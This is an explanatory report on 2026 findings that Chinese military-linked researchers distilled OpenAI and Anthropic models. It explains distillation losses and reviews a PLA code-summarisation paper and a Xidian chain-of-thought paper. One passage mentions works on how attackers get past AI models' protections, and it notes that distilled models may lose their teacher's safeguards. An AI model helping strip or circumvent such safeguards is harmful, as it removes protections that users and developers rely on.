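# Chinese military researchers' use of US AI models to train defence systems

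## What was reported in July 2026, and how distillation works

Researchers in China's armed forces, and in universities with ties to them, have trained their own AI systems on the outputs of models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters reported this on 31 July 2026 in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), after reviewing more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Some of the papers come from units and universities of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Others come from the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, or from civilian bodies with documented ties to the armed forces or the arms industry. The term "military-linked" covers all of these, though some links are much stronger than others.

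The technique at issue is distillation, which means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually much smaller, so it costs less to run and fits on hardware that its owner controls, such as a single workstation or the computer aboard a drone. This is useful to China's military because it cannot send classified material to a foreign company's servers, and because US export controls limit China's supply of the chips that large models need. Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries the Reuters article in full, adds that China's central and local governments direct subsidies and research money to models light enough for drones and satellites.

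Distillation is legal, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute between the US and China is over unauthorised distillation, in which a developer breaks the terms or access rules set by the teacher model's owner. US officials and some researchers call this "adversarial distillation". OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids such use without permission, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese government rejects the American accusations, and its commerce ministry says many US companies distil Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

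### The two investigations

Most of the evidence came through one analyst, Sunny Cheung, a fellow of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Cheung analysed more than 60 of the papers and gave the research to Reuters. Cheung published the Jamestown account, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), on 30 July, a day before the Reuters article. Reuters says it verified these papers but does not describe how. It also says it found about two dozen further military-linked cases, which bring the total to the "more than 80". The two publications therefore rest largely on the same papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

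Cheung objects that unauthorised distillation breaks Western companies' terms of use and gives Chinese developers a shortcut to abilities that others paid to build. Cheung's most serious objection is that some of the resulting models serve military and public security purposes, possibly without the safeguards of the originals. Cheung considers ordinary distillation good for competition, and judges that distilling Western models is important but not decisive for Chinese AI.

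Anthropic told Reuters that it does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to firms under Beijing's control, that it monitors for violations, and that a distilled model may lose its teacher's safeguards. OpenAI, the other American developer, did not respond, nor did the White House, the Pentagon, the PLA or China's foreign ministry. OpenAI's silence matters more than the others' because its models appear as teachers more often than Anthropic's in the cases the two reports describe, and neither report explains which accounts the researchers used to access OpenAI's models.

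In June 2025 the security firm Recorded Future (2025) had already judged that Chinese military intelligence work very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI, alongside Chinese ones. The July 2026 reports added that some Chinese researchers were using American models to train other models, which would keep working if the American company cut off access. In November 2026 Reuters followed up with a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, in which most of the examples were civilian. The version in AsiaOne describes distillation as having moved from academic experiments into mainstream Chinese industry.

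### Distillation with the teacher's probabilities

"Distillation" refers to two different procedures, and which one a research group can use depends on what it can get from the teacher model. The older procedure needs the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named it and gave it its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others.

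A model that classifies photographs first computes a score for every class it knows. It then turns the scores into probabilities with this formula, the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of class i, and T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher scores a photograph of a ship 4 for "ship", 2 for "boat" and 0 for "buoy". At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63. Dividing each by 63 gives the probabilities. At temperature 2 the formula halves every score before taking the exponential, and the probabilities move closer together.

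| Class | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Boat | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Buoy | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

(The T = 1 column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

A human would label this photograph "ship". The teacher's probabilities also show that the picture looks much more like a boat than a buoy. Hinton and colleagues attributed the value of distillation to these small probabilities on wrong answers, which reveal how the teacher generalises. In their example, a good model will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is much less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A well-trained network puts nearly all its probability on one class, so these useful differences become tiny. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives this as the reason for raising the temperature.

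During training the student tries to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. In distillation the loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − a) · CE(label, student) + a · T² · KL(teacher_T ‖ student_T)

The first part, the cross-entropy CE, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, measures how far the student's probabilities q lie from the teacher's probabilities p, both at temperature T. It equals Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i) and falls to zero only when the two sets match. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much the smaller weight on the labels. (They wrote the second part as a cross-entropy too, which differs from KL only by an amount that the student cannot change.)

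Two imaginary students show what the second part does. Both give "ship", the right answer, a score of 4. The first also matches the teacher on the other two scores, with 2 for "boat" and 0 for "buoy", while the second has those two swapped. At temperature 1 each student gives "ship" a probability of 0.87, so the label part of the loss is 0.14 for both, and training on labels alone would not distinguish between them. At temperature 2 the divergence from the teacher is zero for the first student and about 0.155 for the second, which the factor T² = 4 raises to 0.62. With a = 0.5, the total loss is 0.07 for the first student and 0.38 for the second. Training will therefore push the second student to score "boat" above "buoy", reflecting a resemblance between ships and boats that the labels don't record.

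Raising the temperature shrinks the second part's corrections to the student roughly in proportion to 1/T². The factor T² restores them, so an experimenter can try different temperatures without upsetting the balance between the two parts. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

The first experiments in the 2015 paper, on images of handwritten digits, show how much this can transfer. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted one number in the trained network to correct its bias against the digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities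 the large network gave that digit on images of other digits.

This form of distillation suits groups that have a copy of the teacher model, either because they trained it or because it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and change its trained weights. It does not suit GPT-3.5 or Claude, which are closed models that outsiders can query but not download.

### Distillation from text alone

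A program reaches a closed model through an API, an interface that passes requests to the owner's servers and returns the reply. The reply is normally text, without the full set of probabilities behind each word, but developers can still distil from it. *EasyDistill* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit from Alibaba's cloud division, supports both "white-box" distillation, which uses access to the teacher model's internal workings, and "black-box" distillation, which works without it.

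The text-only procedure is simple enough to appear in product manuals. Alibaba Cloud's *蒸馏DeepSeek-R1等深度推理大模型*, a guide to distilling reasoning models, has the customer prepare a set of instructions, let the teacher write a response to each, and train the smaller model on the pairs. This last step is fine-tuning: further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The student reads the question x and has to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one:

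loss = − Σ_t ln p_student(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Each y_t is the token that the teacher wrote at position t. If the answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. Training that raises the first probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.43. This is the label part of the earlier formula, with the teacher's words in place of a human label. The student receives the word the teacher chose but not the probabilities of the alternatives, so in the photograph example it would get "ship" without the 0.12 for "boat". Asking the teacher the same question many times recovers some of this information, because "boat" will appear in about twelve replies out of a hundred, but each repetition requires another query.

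A civilian project shows that distillation can work with a few thousand answers from a US model. According to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in a November 2024 paper that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with the smaller GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters (the learned numbers usually counted to measure a model's size). So few answers cost little to buy, and the team could keep and reuse them. The researchers also warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others to make the next advance.

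Narrow tasks need far more examples if the student model is small and has had little prior training. For *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (2023), Su and McMillan, two computer scientists at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, collected 2.15 million one-sentence descriptions of computer code from GPT-3.5 and trained a range of smaller models on them. A student with 350 million parameters, small enough for one ordinary graphics processor, could match GPT-3.5 at that task. Drawing on earlier research, they warn that a small model that tries to imitate everything ChatGPT does will probably fail on requests unlike its training examples, and that the benefit of distillation lies in specialising. Trevor Koverko, a co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters much the same about the military cases, saying that distillation moves selected abilities into a cheaper system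 under local control but leaves the developer dependent on the frontier models for the rest.

Developers most want a teacher's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. In one simple problem, a shop has 14 lamps, receives three boxes of six, and sells eight. A student trained on only the question and the answer, 24, can learn to produce that answer by memorising it or by using a shortcut that fails on the next problem. If the teacher writes "3 × 6 = 18; 14 + 18 = 32; 32 − 8 = 24", the student has three small steps to imitate, each within the reach of a modest model. It also learns to write out its steps, so it can use its own intermediate results when solving new problems. The student can still learn faulty reasoning, because a chain with a bad step sometimes ends in the right number, and a developer who checks only final answers will keep it.

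Reasoning of this kind is expensive to obtain any other way. Alibaba Cloud notes that human annotators can hardly supply the chains of thought that hard reasoning tasks require. Cheung argues that Chinese distillers mainly want reasoning because it is among the most expensive abilities to develop and the one in which American laboratories lead most clearly.

### What the papers contain

Whether the military papers bear this out depends on what is in them, and the public can see only a part. Neither Reuters nor Jamestown published a list of the 80-odd documents. The Jamestown report has 14 notes, several of which cite Western research, a legal article or work by civilian groups, and the Reuters article describes five papers and no patent. Together the two describe twelve military-linked works. Seven of them build or discuss systems for a practical task:

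| Institution | Subject of the work | US teacher named |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | Summaries of computer code | GPT-3.5 |
| Xidian University and an armed police laboratory | Step-by-step reasoning | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
| North University of China | Text classification for social media monitoring | Claude 3 Haiku |
| PLA National University of Defence Technology | Image processing on drones | None |
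| PLA Academy of Military Sciences | Target recognition at sea | None |
| China Electronics Technology Group, smart city institute | Recognition of faces by street cameras | None |
| China Electronics Technology Group, 30th Research Institute | Analysis of cyber threats | None |

In the lower four rows, the researchers appear to have used their own models or Chinese ones. Cheung writes the same about most public security research, the field in which the report places the two institutes of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company. For the two PLA papers on drones and naval targets, Reuters describes the compression of an image model and names no foreign teacher model. US models could still have contributed indirectly, because some Chinese commercial models may have been trained on their outputs, but the evidence for that is separate.

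The other five works are about how attackers might get past an AI model's protections and how its owner might defend it.

Three of the twelve name an American model as the teacher. One civilian paper does too, in which a team at Guizhou Minzu University, for which Cheung reports no military tie, distilled GPT-3.5. The Reuters article opens by attributing the use of OpenAI and Anthropic outputs to a review of more than 80 documents, but it does not say how many of those documents involve an American model. It finds that distillation is in wide use among military-linked researchers, which includes those who shrink their own image models. The number involving an American model could be well above three, but nobody outside the two organisations can tell without the list.

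The same three papers only weakly support the idea that reasoning is the main target. Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models. Only one of the publicly described military-linked cases closely fits that description. For the Xidian and armed police paper, *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought* (2024), Li, Pu and colleagues collected worked solutions to public puzzle sets. Unit 96941 took one-sentence summaries from its teacher model, and the North University group, according to Reuters, took synthetic examples for a classifier. The teacher models were also not the strongest of their time. OpenAI had surpassed GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 by March 2023, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest and cheapest model in its family. The named papers do not establish Cheung's broader statement, though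 it may well hold for the unpublished remainder of the 60 papers.

Notes 9, 10 and 13 in the Jamestown report seem to have been mixed up. The passage on the North University classifier cites a paper by other researchers about military command systems, while the title that fits the classifier appears in note 10. Cheung also writes that the 30th Research Institute has built tools for intelligence collection and for tracing cyberattacks, but judging by its title, the work cited is a survey of what language models can do in that field. These discrepancies do not affect the three cases involving American teacher models, whose details other sources confirm.

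### The publication lag

Publication delays may also explain the age of the teacher models. Cheung points out that internal reviews and slow production at Chinese academic and military journals delay publication by one to two years. Papers from 2025 and 2026 would then describe experiments on American models from 2023 and 2024, and Cheung concludes that they show the minimum of China's present capabilities. Chinese institutions also have reasons to keep such work quiet. Besides the legal risk, admitting that they depend on American models would embarrass a government that promotes technological self-reliance.

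The dates of individual papers partly support this. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the paper from Unit 96941, used a teacher that was more than two years old when the paper appeared in a military journal. The Xidian paper took at most eight months from experiment to print. OpenAI released its teacher, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, in September 2023, and the journal received the paper on 2 April 2024 and printed it in May. Civilian researchers can be quicker still. The Shanghai team published its work with o1 in November 2024, two months after OpenAI first released a version of that model. A lag of one to two years is therefore not a general rule, and an old teacher in a recent paper may have been chosen because it was cheaper.

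Cheung's inference still holds in a weaker form. If civilian groups in China adopt a new American model within weeks, military researchers with the same training and access to the same journals could do so too, and their results might be published much later or never. The published papers then give a minimum for what such researchers have tried. They are a poorer guide to what the PLA has in service, because a journal article can describe work that no unit adopted. The two reports mostly describe proposals, simulations and laboratory tests. The North University researchers suggest uses for their classifier, and the Academy of Military Sciences ran its target recognition in simulated operations.

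## PLA Unit 96941: a code-summarising model trained on GPT-3.5

One of the three military-linked papers known to name an American teacher model comes from a numbered unit of the PLA itself. Six researchers (You et al.), who all list Unit 96941 in Beijing as their affiliation, published it in 2025 in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*. They set out to automate code summarisation, which means writing a short description, usually one sentence, of what a piece of code does.

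A large program contains thousands of small blocks of code, called methods or functions, that each do one job. A programmer new to a method can work through it line by line or read the one-sentence summary that an earlier programmer left above it. Su and McMillan, the two Notre Dame computer scientists, give the example "changes all visible polygons to the color blue". Many methods have no summary, and many existing summaries are poor.

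ChatGPT and similar products write these summaries well. You et al. object that programmers who use them must send their code to an untrusted third party, which many organisations cannot accept. They instead train a small open-source model on examples of GPT-3.5's output. They report that a 350-million-parameter model trained this way is comparable to GPT-3.5 at this one task.

The method can protect secret code by keeping it away from GPT-3.5. A developer distils GPT-3.5 using only public code, such as open-source programs, then copies the student model to a machine with no outside connection and only then gives it secret code. This works as long as the secret code resembles the public code, and much of it will, since a routine that sorts a list looks much the same in a missile program as in an online shop.

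### An American paper with nearly the same abstract

Su and McMillan had published the same idea in August 2023, about two years earlier. The two abstracts state the same problem and the same solution in the same order, and in much the same words:

| Point | Su and McMillan | You and colleagues, English abstract |
|---|---|---|
| What a summary is | "a brief natural language description of source code" | "a short natural language description of source code" |
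| The problem | code goes "to untrusted third parties for processing" | code goes "to an untrusted third party for processing" |
| Why it matters | "not acceptable to many organizations" | "unacceptable to many organizations" |
| The method | "a process related to knowledge distillation" | "a process related to knowledge distillation" |
| Teacher | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Size of student | 350 million parameters | 350 million parameters |

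The Chinese abstract adds no finding of its own, and it leaves out the polygon example and the American authors' remark that their model runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

The body of the paper also resembles Su and McMillan's. Cheung quotes a sentence from it reporting no significant differences between the two models' summaries in "accuracy, completeness, or concision", and Su and McMillan reported the same result on the same three qualities. This is weaker evidence of a connection than the abstracts, because researchers have judged code summaries by those qualities since 2010. The student model's size is not conclusive either, as Salesforce's CodeGen, a well-known code model from 2022, also has a 350-million-parameter version. But two teams working separately would be unlikely to write the same sequence of sentences in their abstracts.

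None of this shows misconduct. The Chinese paper, by You and colleagues, may cite Su and McMillan and describe the work as a replication, and replications often stay close to the original. The free version on the journal's page stops after the first sentence, leaving out about 15,000 characters. The abstract does not identify the code given to GPT-3.5, the number of examples, the scores or who judged the summaries. The American paper gives all of these for its own experiment and is the best available guide to what such work involves.

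### How Su and McMillan trained their model

Su and McMillan used code in Java, a widely used programming language, from a public collection of more than 50,000 projects. They used about 170,000 methods with summaries by the projects' own programmers for training, and another 8,000 for testing. In June 2023 they sent all of these to GPT-3.5, along with two million methods that had no human summary. Each request consisted of the instruction "Write a one sentence description of this Java method", followed by the code. They discarded about 20,000 replies that were empty or not in English and kept about 2.15 million. GPT-3.5's summaries averaged 18 words in the sample they measured, so the full set comes to roughly 40 million words.

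The researchers also checked whether GPT-3.5's summaries were good enough to train on. Fifteen people in the US and Britain with computing degrees each compared GPT-3.5's summaries of 30 methods with those by the original programmers. The raters preferred GPT-3.5's summary in 80% of cases and the programmer's in 18%. They rated 90% of GPT-3.5's summaries as accurate, compared with 74% of the programmers'. The programmers' summaries did better only on concision, averaging eight words.

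The student, called jam, is a small language model similar in design to OpenAI's older GPT-2. It had already been trained on 52 million Java methods to predict code. Su and McMillan fine-tuned it on methods that were each joined to GPT-3.5's summary. Training the 350-million-parameter version on the full set took 10.5 hours on a workstation with an Nvidia RTX A5000, a professional graphics card.

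To measure how closely a student imitated its teacher, they used a score called METEOR, which compares two sentences word by word. In its original form, from 2005, the formula is:

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

score = F × (1 − 0.5 × (c / m)³)

P is the share of the student's words that match the teacher's, and R is the share of the teacher's words that the student matched. The number of matching words is m, and c is the number of unbroken runs they form, so the second line lowers the score more when the matching words are scattered. If the teacher writes "sorts the list by date" and the student writes "sorts the list", all three of the student's words match, so P is 1. They cover only three of the teacher's five words, so R is 0.6. F is then 6 / 9.6, or 0.625. The three words form one run, which lowers the score slightly to 0.61. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100, so they would report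 61. The formula gives R far more weight than P, so leaving out a word lowers the score more than adding an unnecessary one.

Su and McMillan trained students of several sizes on different amounts of GPT-3.5's output. The largest was StarCoder, an openly available code model with 15.5 billion parameters. The METEOR scores were:

| Student's parameters | 170,000 examples | 620,000 | 1.25 million | 2.15 million |
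|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 million | 33.9 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 32.1 |
| 110 million | 36.7 | 34.0 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| 350 million | 40.7 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| 15.5 billion (StarCoder) | 44.8 | 45.6 | 46.4 | not trained |

The 350-million-parameter model trained on 2.15 million of GPT-3.5's answers scored the same as StarCoder trained on 170,000. StarCoder is 44 times larger and took 28 hours to train on the smaller set. Extra examples did little to help models below a certain size, and the smallest model did best with the fewest, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to learn from more. Su and McMillan never trained StarCoder on the full set, which they estimated would take 14 days. They recommend the 350-million-parameter model as the best balance of cost and quality.

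These scores could be too high if the model was trained on the methods used to test it. Su and McMillan write that they made training examples from all 2.15 million summaries, which by their own description include those of the 8,000 test methods. They probably held those back, since jam's earlier training had excluded them, but they do not say so.

### How close the student came to GPT-3.5

A model can score well on METEOR by reproducing GPT-3.5's mistakes, so Su and McMillan also had people compare the summaries. Fifteen new participants made 450 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the 350-million-parameter student, without knowing which model had written which summary. They preferred GPT-3.5 in 52% of cases and the student in 46%, and were undecided in the rest. On a four-point scale for accuracy, GPT-3.5 averaged 3.11 and the student 3.05. None of the differences in accuracy, completeness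 or concision was statistically significant.

The Chinese paper repeats this finding, but a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and the study may have been too small to detect it. If each of the 450 comparisons were a fair coin toss, a gap at least as wide as 52 to 46 would occur about one time in five. When five other people judged 150 of the same methods, they preferred GPT-3.5 by 56% to 43%. GPT-3.5 probably kept a small lead, but the result is still striking for such a small model.

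Su and McMillan also trained one student on the 170,000 summaries by human programmers and another on GPT-3.5's summaries of the same methods. People preferred the summaries from the student trained on GPT-3.5's output in 71% of cases and those from the other student in 24%, though people's separate ratings of the two for accuracy, completeness and concision did not differ significantly. A military unit could therefore have built a summariser from public code and human comments, without an American model as teacher, but readers would have liked its summaries less.

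### Whether the unit used OpenAI's service at all

Su and McMillan, whose work the US National Science Foundation helped fund, put their code, GPT-3.5's replies and their trained model online for anyone to download. You and colleagues may have repeated the whole experiment, sending their own requests to GPT-3.5. They could also have trained a student model on the replies Su and McMillan had already collected, or tested the finished American model. Their statement that they used "example output generated by GPT-3.5" would be true even if they had only downloaded that output.

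OpenAI could have detected the work and cut off access only if the unit sent its own requests to GPT-3.5, which would have required a paid account and left a record of millions of requests. It could not have done so if the unit downloaded the replies from a public website. Neither Cheung nor the public part of the Chinese paper settles which happened. Cheung writes that the unit made "a series of smaller models", which would fit a repeat of the American experiment, which trained student models of several sizes, but also other designs.

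Cheung attributes the old models in recent Chinese papers to slow publication, but You and colleagues may have used GPT-3.5 because the American study they followed had used it, or because its replies were already available to download. In that case, their choice of teacher model doesn't indicate which American models the unit could use in 2025.

### The claim about sensitive military code

Reuters gave a more alarming account, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). It reported that the unit's researchers described using GPT-3.5 "to process sensitive military source code". The article then explains that they considered third-party models unsuitable for classified information, so they trained a domestic model on GPT-3.5's summaries to run entirely inside Chinese military networks.

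These statements are hard to reconcile. If the researchers had sent sensitive code to GPT-3.5, they would have given it to an American company and created the problem they set out to solve. The abstract does not mention military code, classified information or military networks. The paper's three keywords are "code summarization", "large model" and "knowledge distillation", and its library classification places it under software and artificial intelligence. Cheung, who quotes from the body of the paper, does not mention military code either.

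On the public evidence, it is unlikely that sensitive code went to OpenAI. Reuters says it verified the papers, and the body of this one may discuss military software as the intended use. Most likely, GPT-3.5 summarised code of some kind, the resulting student model was meant for code that the unit could not send out, and the article conflated the two steps. The unit might still have been tempted to send samples of military software, perhaps with the revealing parts removed, because a student model learns best from examples that resemble its later work. But it would be strange to admit this in an openly published paper, and Su and McMillan's results show that 2.15 million public methods are enough to train a good summariser.

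The word "domestic" is also doubtful. The abstract of the paper by You and colleagues calls the student an "open source model" without naming it. If they started from jam, both the student and its teacher, GPT-3.5, were American models.

### Which part of the PLA the unit belongs to

PLA units usually appear in public under a five-digit number instead of their real name, and the two reports differ on what 96941 refers to. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit without giving a basis for the description. Cheung writes that it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles. He bases this on a Jamestown handbook on the PLA that lists all unit numbers beginning with 96 under that service.

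Japanese research supports this rule. *中国におけるロケット軍建設* (千綿, 2025), a study on the Japanese defence ministry's website, lists more than 30 numbered units under three of the Rocket Force's bases, from communications regiments to engineering brigades, and every number begins with 96. Unit 96941 is not among them, but a unit in Beijing could well report to the service's headquarters rather than to one of those bases.

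Both descriptions may be right, since Cheung's concerns the service the unit belongs to and Reuters' concerns the unit's job. A missile force needs intelligence to find its targets and has its own networks to defend. Others can check the stated reason for linking the unit to the Rocket Force, but the only support for its intelligence and cyber role is Reuters' statement.

### What the tool would do for a military programmer

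The unit's job affects how it could use a code summariser. Programmers who maintain missile software might inherit a program with 20,000 methods and few comments, written by people who have since left. The student model could write a sentence describing each method on a workstation inside the closed network. A programmer looking for the code that converts map coordinates could then search the sentences and read only a dozen likely methods. As in a bank, the tool would save time on maintenance and help newcomers learn the system.

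A cyber unit would more often read other people's code. Summaries could help its analysts find the parts of a foreign open-source program that check passwords or handle incoming data, where a flaw would be most useful to an attacker. The summariser would not find the flaw itself, because it describes what each method appears to do separately, without analysing how the methods work together.

It also makes mistakes that a tired reader could miss. One method in Su and McMillan's examples runs a simulation up to a requested time, and stops with an error if that time is earlier than the current one. A student model trained on 170,000 of GPT-3.5's summaries generated a summary in which the error occurs if the requested time "is not found". This sounds plausible, but a programmer who relied on it would look for the fault in the wrong place. In GPT-3.5's own summary, the error at least depended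 on which time came first.

If the unit's model closely follows the American one, it is also limited to summarising Java code in English. The software inside weapons more often uses languages such as C and C++. The American model writes in English because Su and McMillan discarded replies in any other language. You and colleagues may have solved both problems with their own data, but they claim neither improvement in their abstract.

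Other researchers have since distilled abilities that a cyber unit would value more. *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks* (2025) covers detecting defects and duplicated code, with student models of 0.6 million to 124 million parameters. Anyone can download its two teacher models, UniXcoder and ModernBERT, so a group repeating the work would need nothing from OpenAI.

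By the time the paper appeared, a Chinese unit no longer needed GPT-3.5 for summaries. In 2024 Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open-weight models that can describe code, write it and answer questions about it on the user's own machines. The one clear advantage of a student model with 350 million parameters over the larger Qwen models is that it runs on cheaper hardware.

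## Xidian University and an armed police laboratory: copying step-by-step reasoning

For a 2024 paper, Li and colleagues at Xidian University in Xi'an paid for thousands of worked solutions from an OpenAI model and used them to train six much smaller models to reason step by step. Unit 96941, by contrast, may never have contacted OpenAI. The paper's full text, including its method and results, is free to read.

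Four of the five researchers belonged to Xidian's school of computer science. The fifth was a master's student at a counter-terrorism command laboratory in the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police. Xidian is a civilian university with defence ties. Its funders include China's defence-industry regulator and China Electronics Technology Group, the state-owned defence electronics company, according to the encyclopedia article *Xidian University*. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, discusses Xidian in *Understanding Ties Between China's Research Institutions and the PLA* among universities with departments or laboratories whose work could have military uses.

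Nothing else in the paper is military. Li and colleagues name no funder, and the funding field on the journal's web page is blank. Their test questions concern marbles, birthdays and coin tosses, and they mention no use in policing or war. They want reasoning to take little enough computing power to run on small models, which almost any organisation would like. They also suggest that a small model could call on the large one for harder problems, which would be impossible on a closed military network. The police laboratory may have had its own plans for the method, but the paper doesn't mention any.

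### How the researchers collected the reasoning

The basic method comes from South Korea. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had a large OpenAI model solve questions step by step, threw out solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and trained small models on the rest. Li and colleagues kept this design but changed how the large model produces its solutions.

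The researchers used eight public question sets, with 3,235 questions for training and 1,387 for testing. Four of the sets (SingleEq, AddSub, MultiArith and SVAMP) contain school arithmetic word problems. In Date Understanding, the student model must work out a date from a description. In Tracking Shuffled Objects, three people swap balls several times, and the model must identify who ends up with which ball. Last Letter Concatenation requires joining the last letters of four names, and Coin Flip requires working out whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each turned it over or left it alone.

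The teacher was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Cheung calls it InstructGPT, the name of an older family of OpenAI models, and Li and colleagues use that name too. The Korean team had mainly used text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had since retired. The procedure was:

1. The teacher solves every question step by step, without seeing any examples.
2. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the questions into groups with similar numbers.
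3. In each group, the researchers start from the most typical question and work outwards until they find one that the teacher answered correctly. This question and its solution become the group's example.
4. The teacher solves every question again, this time after reading the examples.
5. If the solution already contains the final answer, the researchers extract it. If not, they send a further request for the answer. The Korean method always used two requests, so this halved the cost.
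6. To enlarge the training set, they have the teacher produce eight different solutions to each question, using random variation in its choice of words.

Cheung writes that the researchers improved the data by "manually correcting weaker outputs", but Li and colleagues describe no manual correction. Their "heuristic correction" is the check in step 3, which selects examples with correct answers and doesn't rewrite any. They also write that they filtered the teacher's solutions before training, but they don't say what rule they used. Presumably they followed Ho and colleagues, who compared each final answer with the known answer.

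Collecting the data would have cost about $45 if each request contained 1,000 tokens of examples and each solution ran to 130 tokens. OpenAI charged $1.50 per million tokens of input and $2 per million tokens of output, and eight solutions to each training question make 25,880 solutions. The Korean team had paid $20 per million tokens in 2022 and spent $1,981 on its entire project. An account that spent only $45 would hardly stand out among OpenAI's customers.

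### One question from prompt to training example

In one AddSub question, Jason has 43 blue marbles and 16 red ones, Tom has 24 blue ones, and the task is to work out how many blue marbles they have together. The teacher first receives the question with an instruction to think step by step. It might reply that Jason has 43 blue marbles and Tom has 24, that the red ones do not count, and that 43 + 24 = 67. This matches the known answer, so the solution can serve as an example. If the question is also the most typical of its group, the teacher will receive the question and its solution, along with an example from every other group, whenever it solves a question from the set.

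The teacher then writes up to eight new solutions to the marble question. One might add the two numbers at once, while another might first set the red marbles aside. Each solution becomes a separate training example. Ho and colleagues format each example as the question, followed by a marker, the reasoning, an arrow and the answer.

Ho and colleagues trained their students with the standard loss, the sum of −ln p over the teacher's tokens, where p is the probability the student gives each token. Suppose the student gives the five tokens of "43 + 24 = 67" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.2. The loss is 0.11 + 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.05 + 1.61 = 2.10, and more than three-quarters comes from the final number. The student has to calculate the 67, whereas it can find the 43 and the 24 in the question and learn the layout from other examples.

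One of Ho and colleagues' student models set up the sum for this question correctly but then wrote that 43 + 24 = 77. Most of the errors the researchers found in AddSub and SingleEq were also arithmetic mistakes in otherwise sound reasoning.

### What the students scored

Li and colleagues trained student models that, like the teacher model, were American. They used two sizes each of Google's T5 and Flan-T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2. These models have between 60 million and 355 million parameters, and anyone can download them.

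The paper gives no scores for students without distillation, but Ho and colleagues had tested the same models on the same sets. The table combines the two papers' results for the best of the six students, the 220-million-parameter version of Flan-T5. The first two score columns come from Ho and colleagues and the last three from Li and colleagues. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Question set | No training | Trained on answers only | Trained on one solution per question | Trained on eight | Teacher |
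|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 1.3 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 91.3 |
| AddSub | 0.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 91.1 |
| MultiArith | 5.0 | 16.1 | 19.4 | not given | 98.1 |
| SVAMP | 2.0 | 10.7 | 14.0 | not given | 79.3 |
| Date Understanding | 30.6 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 81.1 | 78.7 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 31.1 | 44.0 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 63.0 |
| Last Letter Concatenation | 0.0 | 45.3 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
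| Coin Flip | 7.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The student remained very poor at arithmetic. After training on the teacher's reasoning, it got about 104 of the 751 questions in the four arithmetic test sets right, compared with 81 for a student trained on the answers alone. The teacher's reasoning gave no advantage over plain answers on dates and coins. It helped a great deal with last letters and with swapped balls, where the student did better than its teacher. Both of these tasks only require the student to repeat one easy step several times and keep track of the result.

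Li and colleagues do not report their training settings, so some of these differences could come from how each team trained its student models. The Korean scores are also somewhat inflated, because Ho and colleagues trained these models for up to 20 rounds and reported the best result on the test questions, when they should have used other questions to choose the stopping point.

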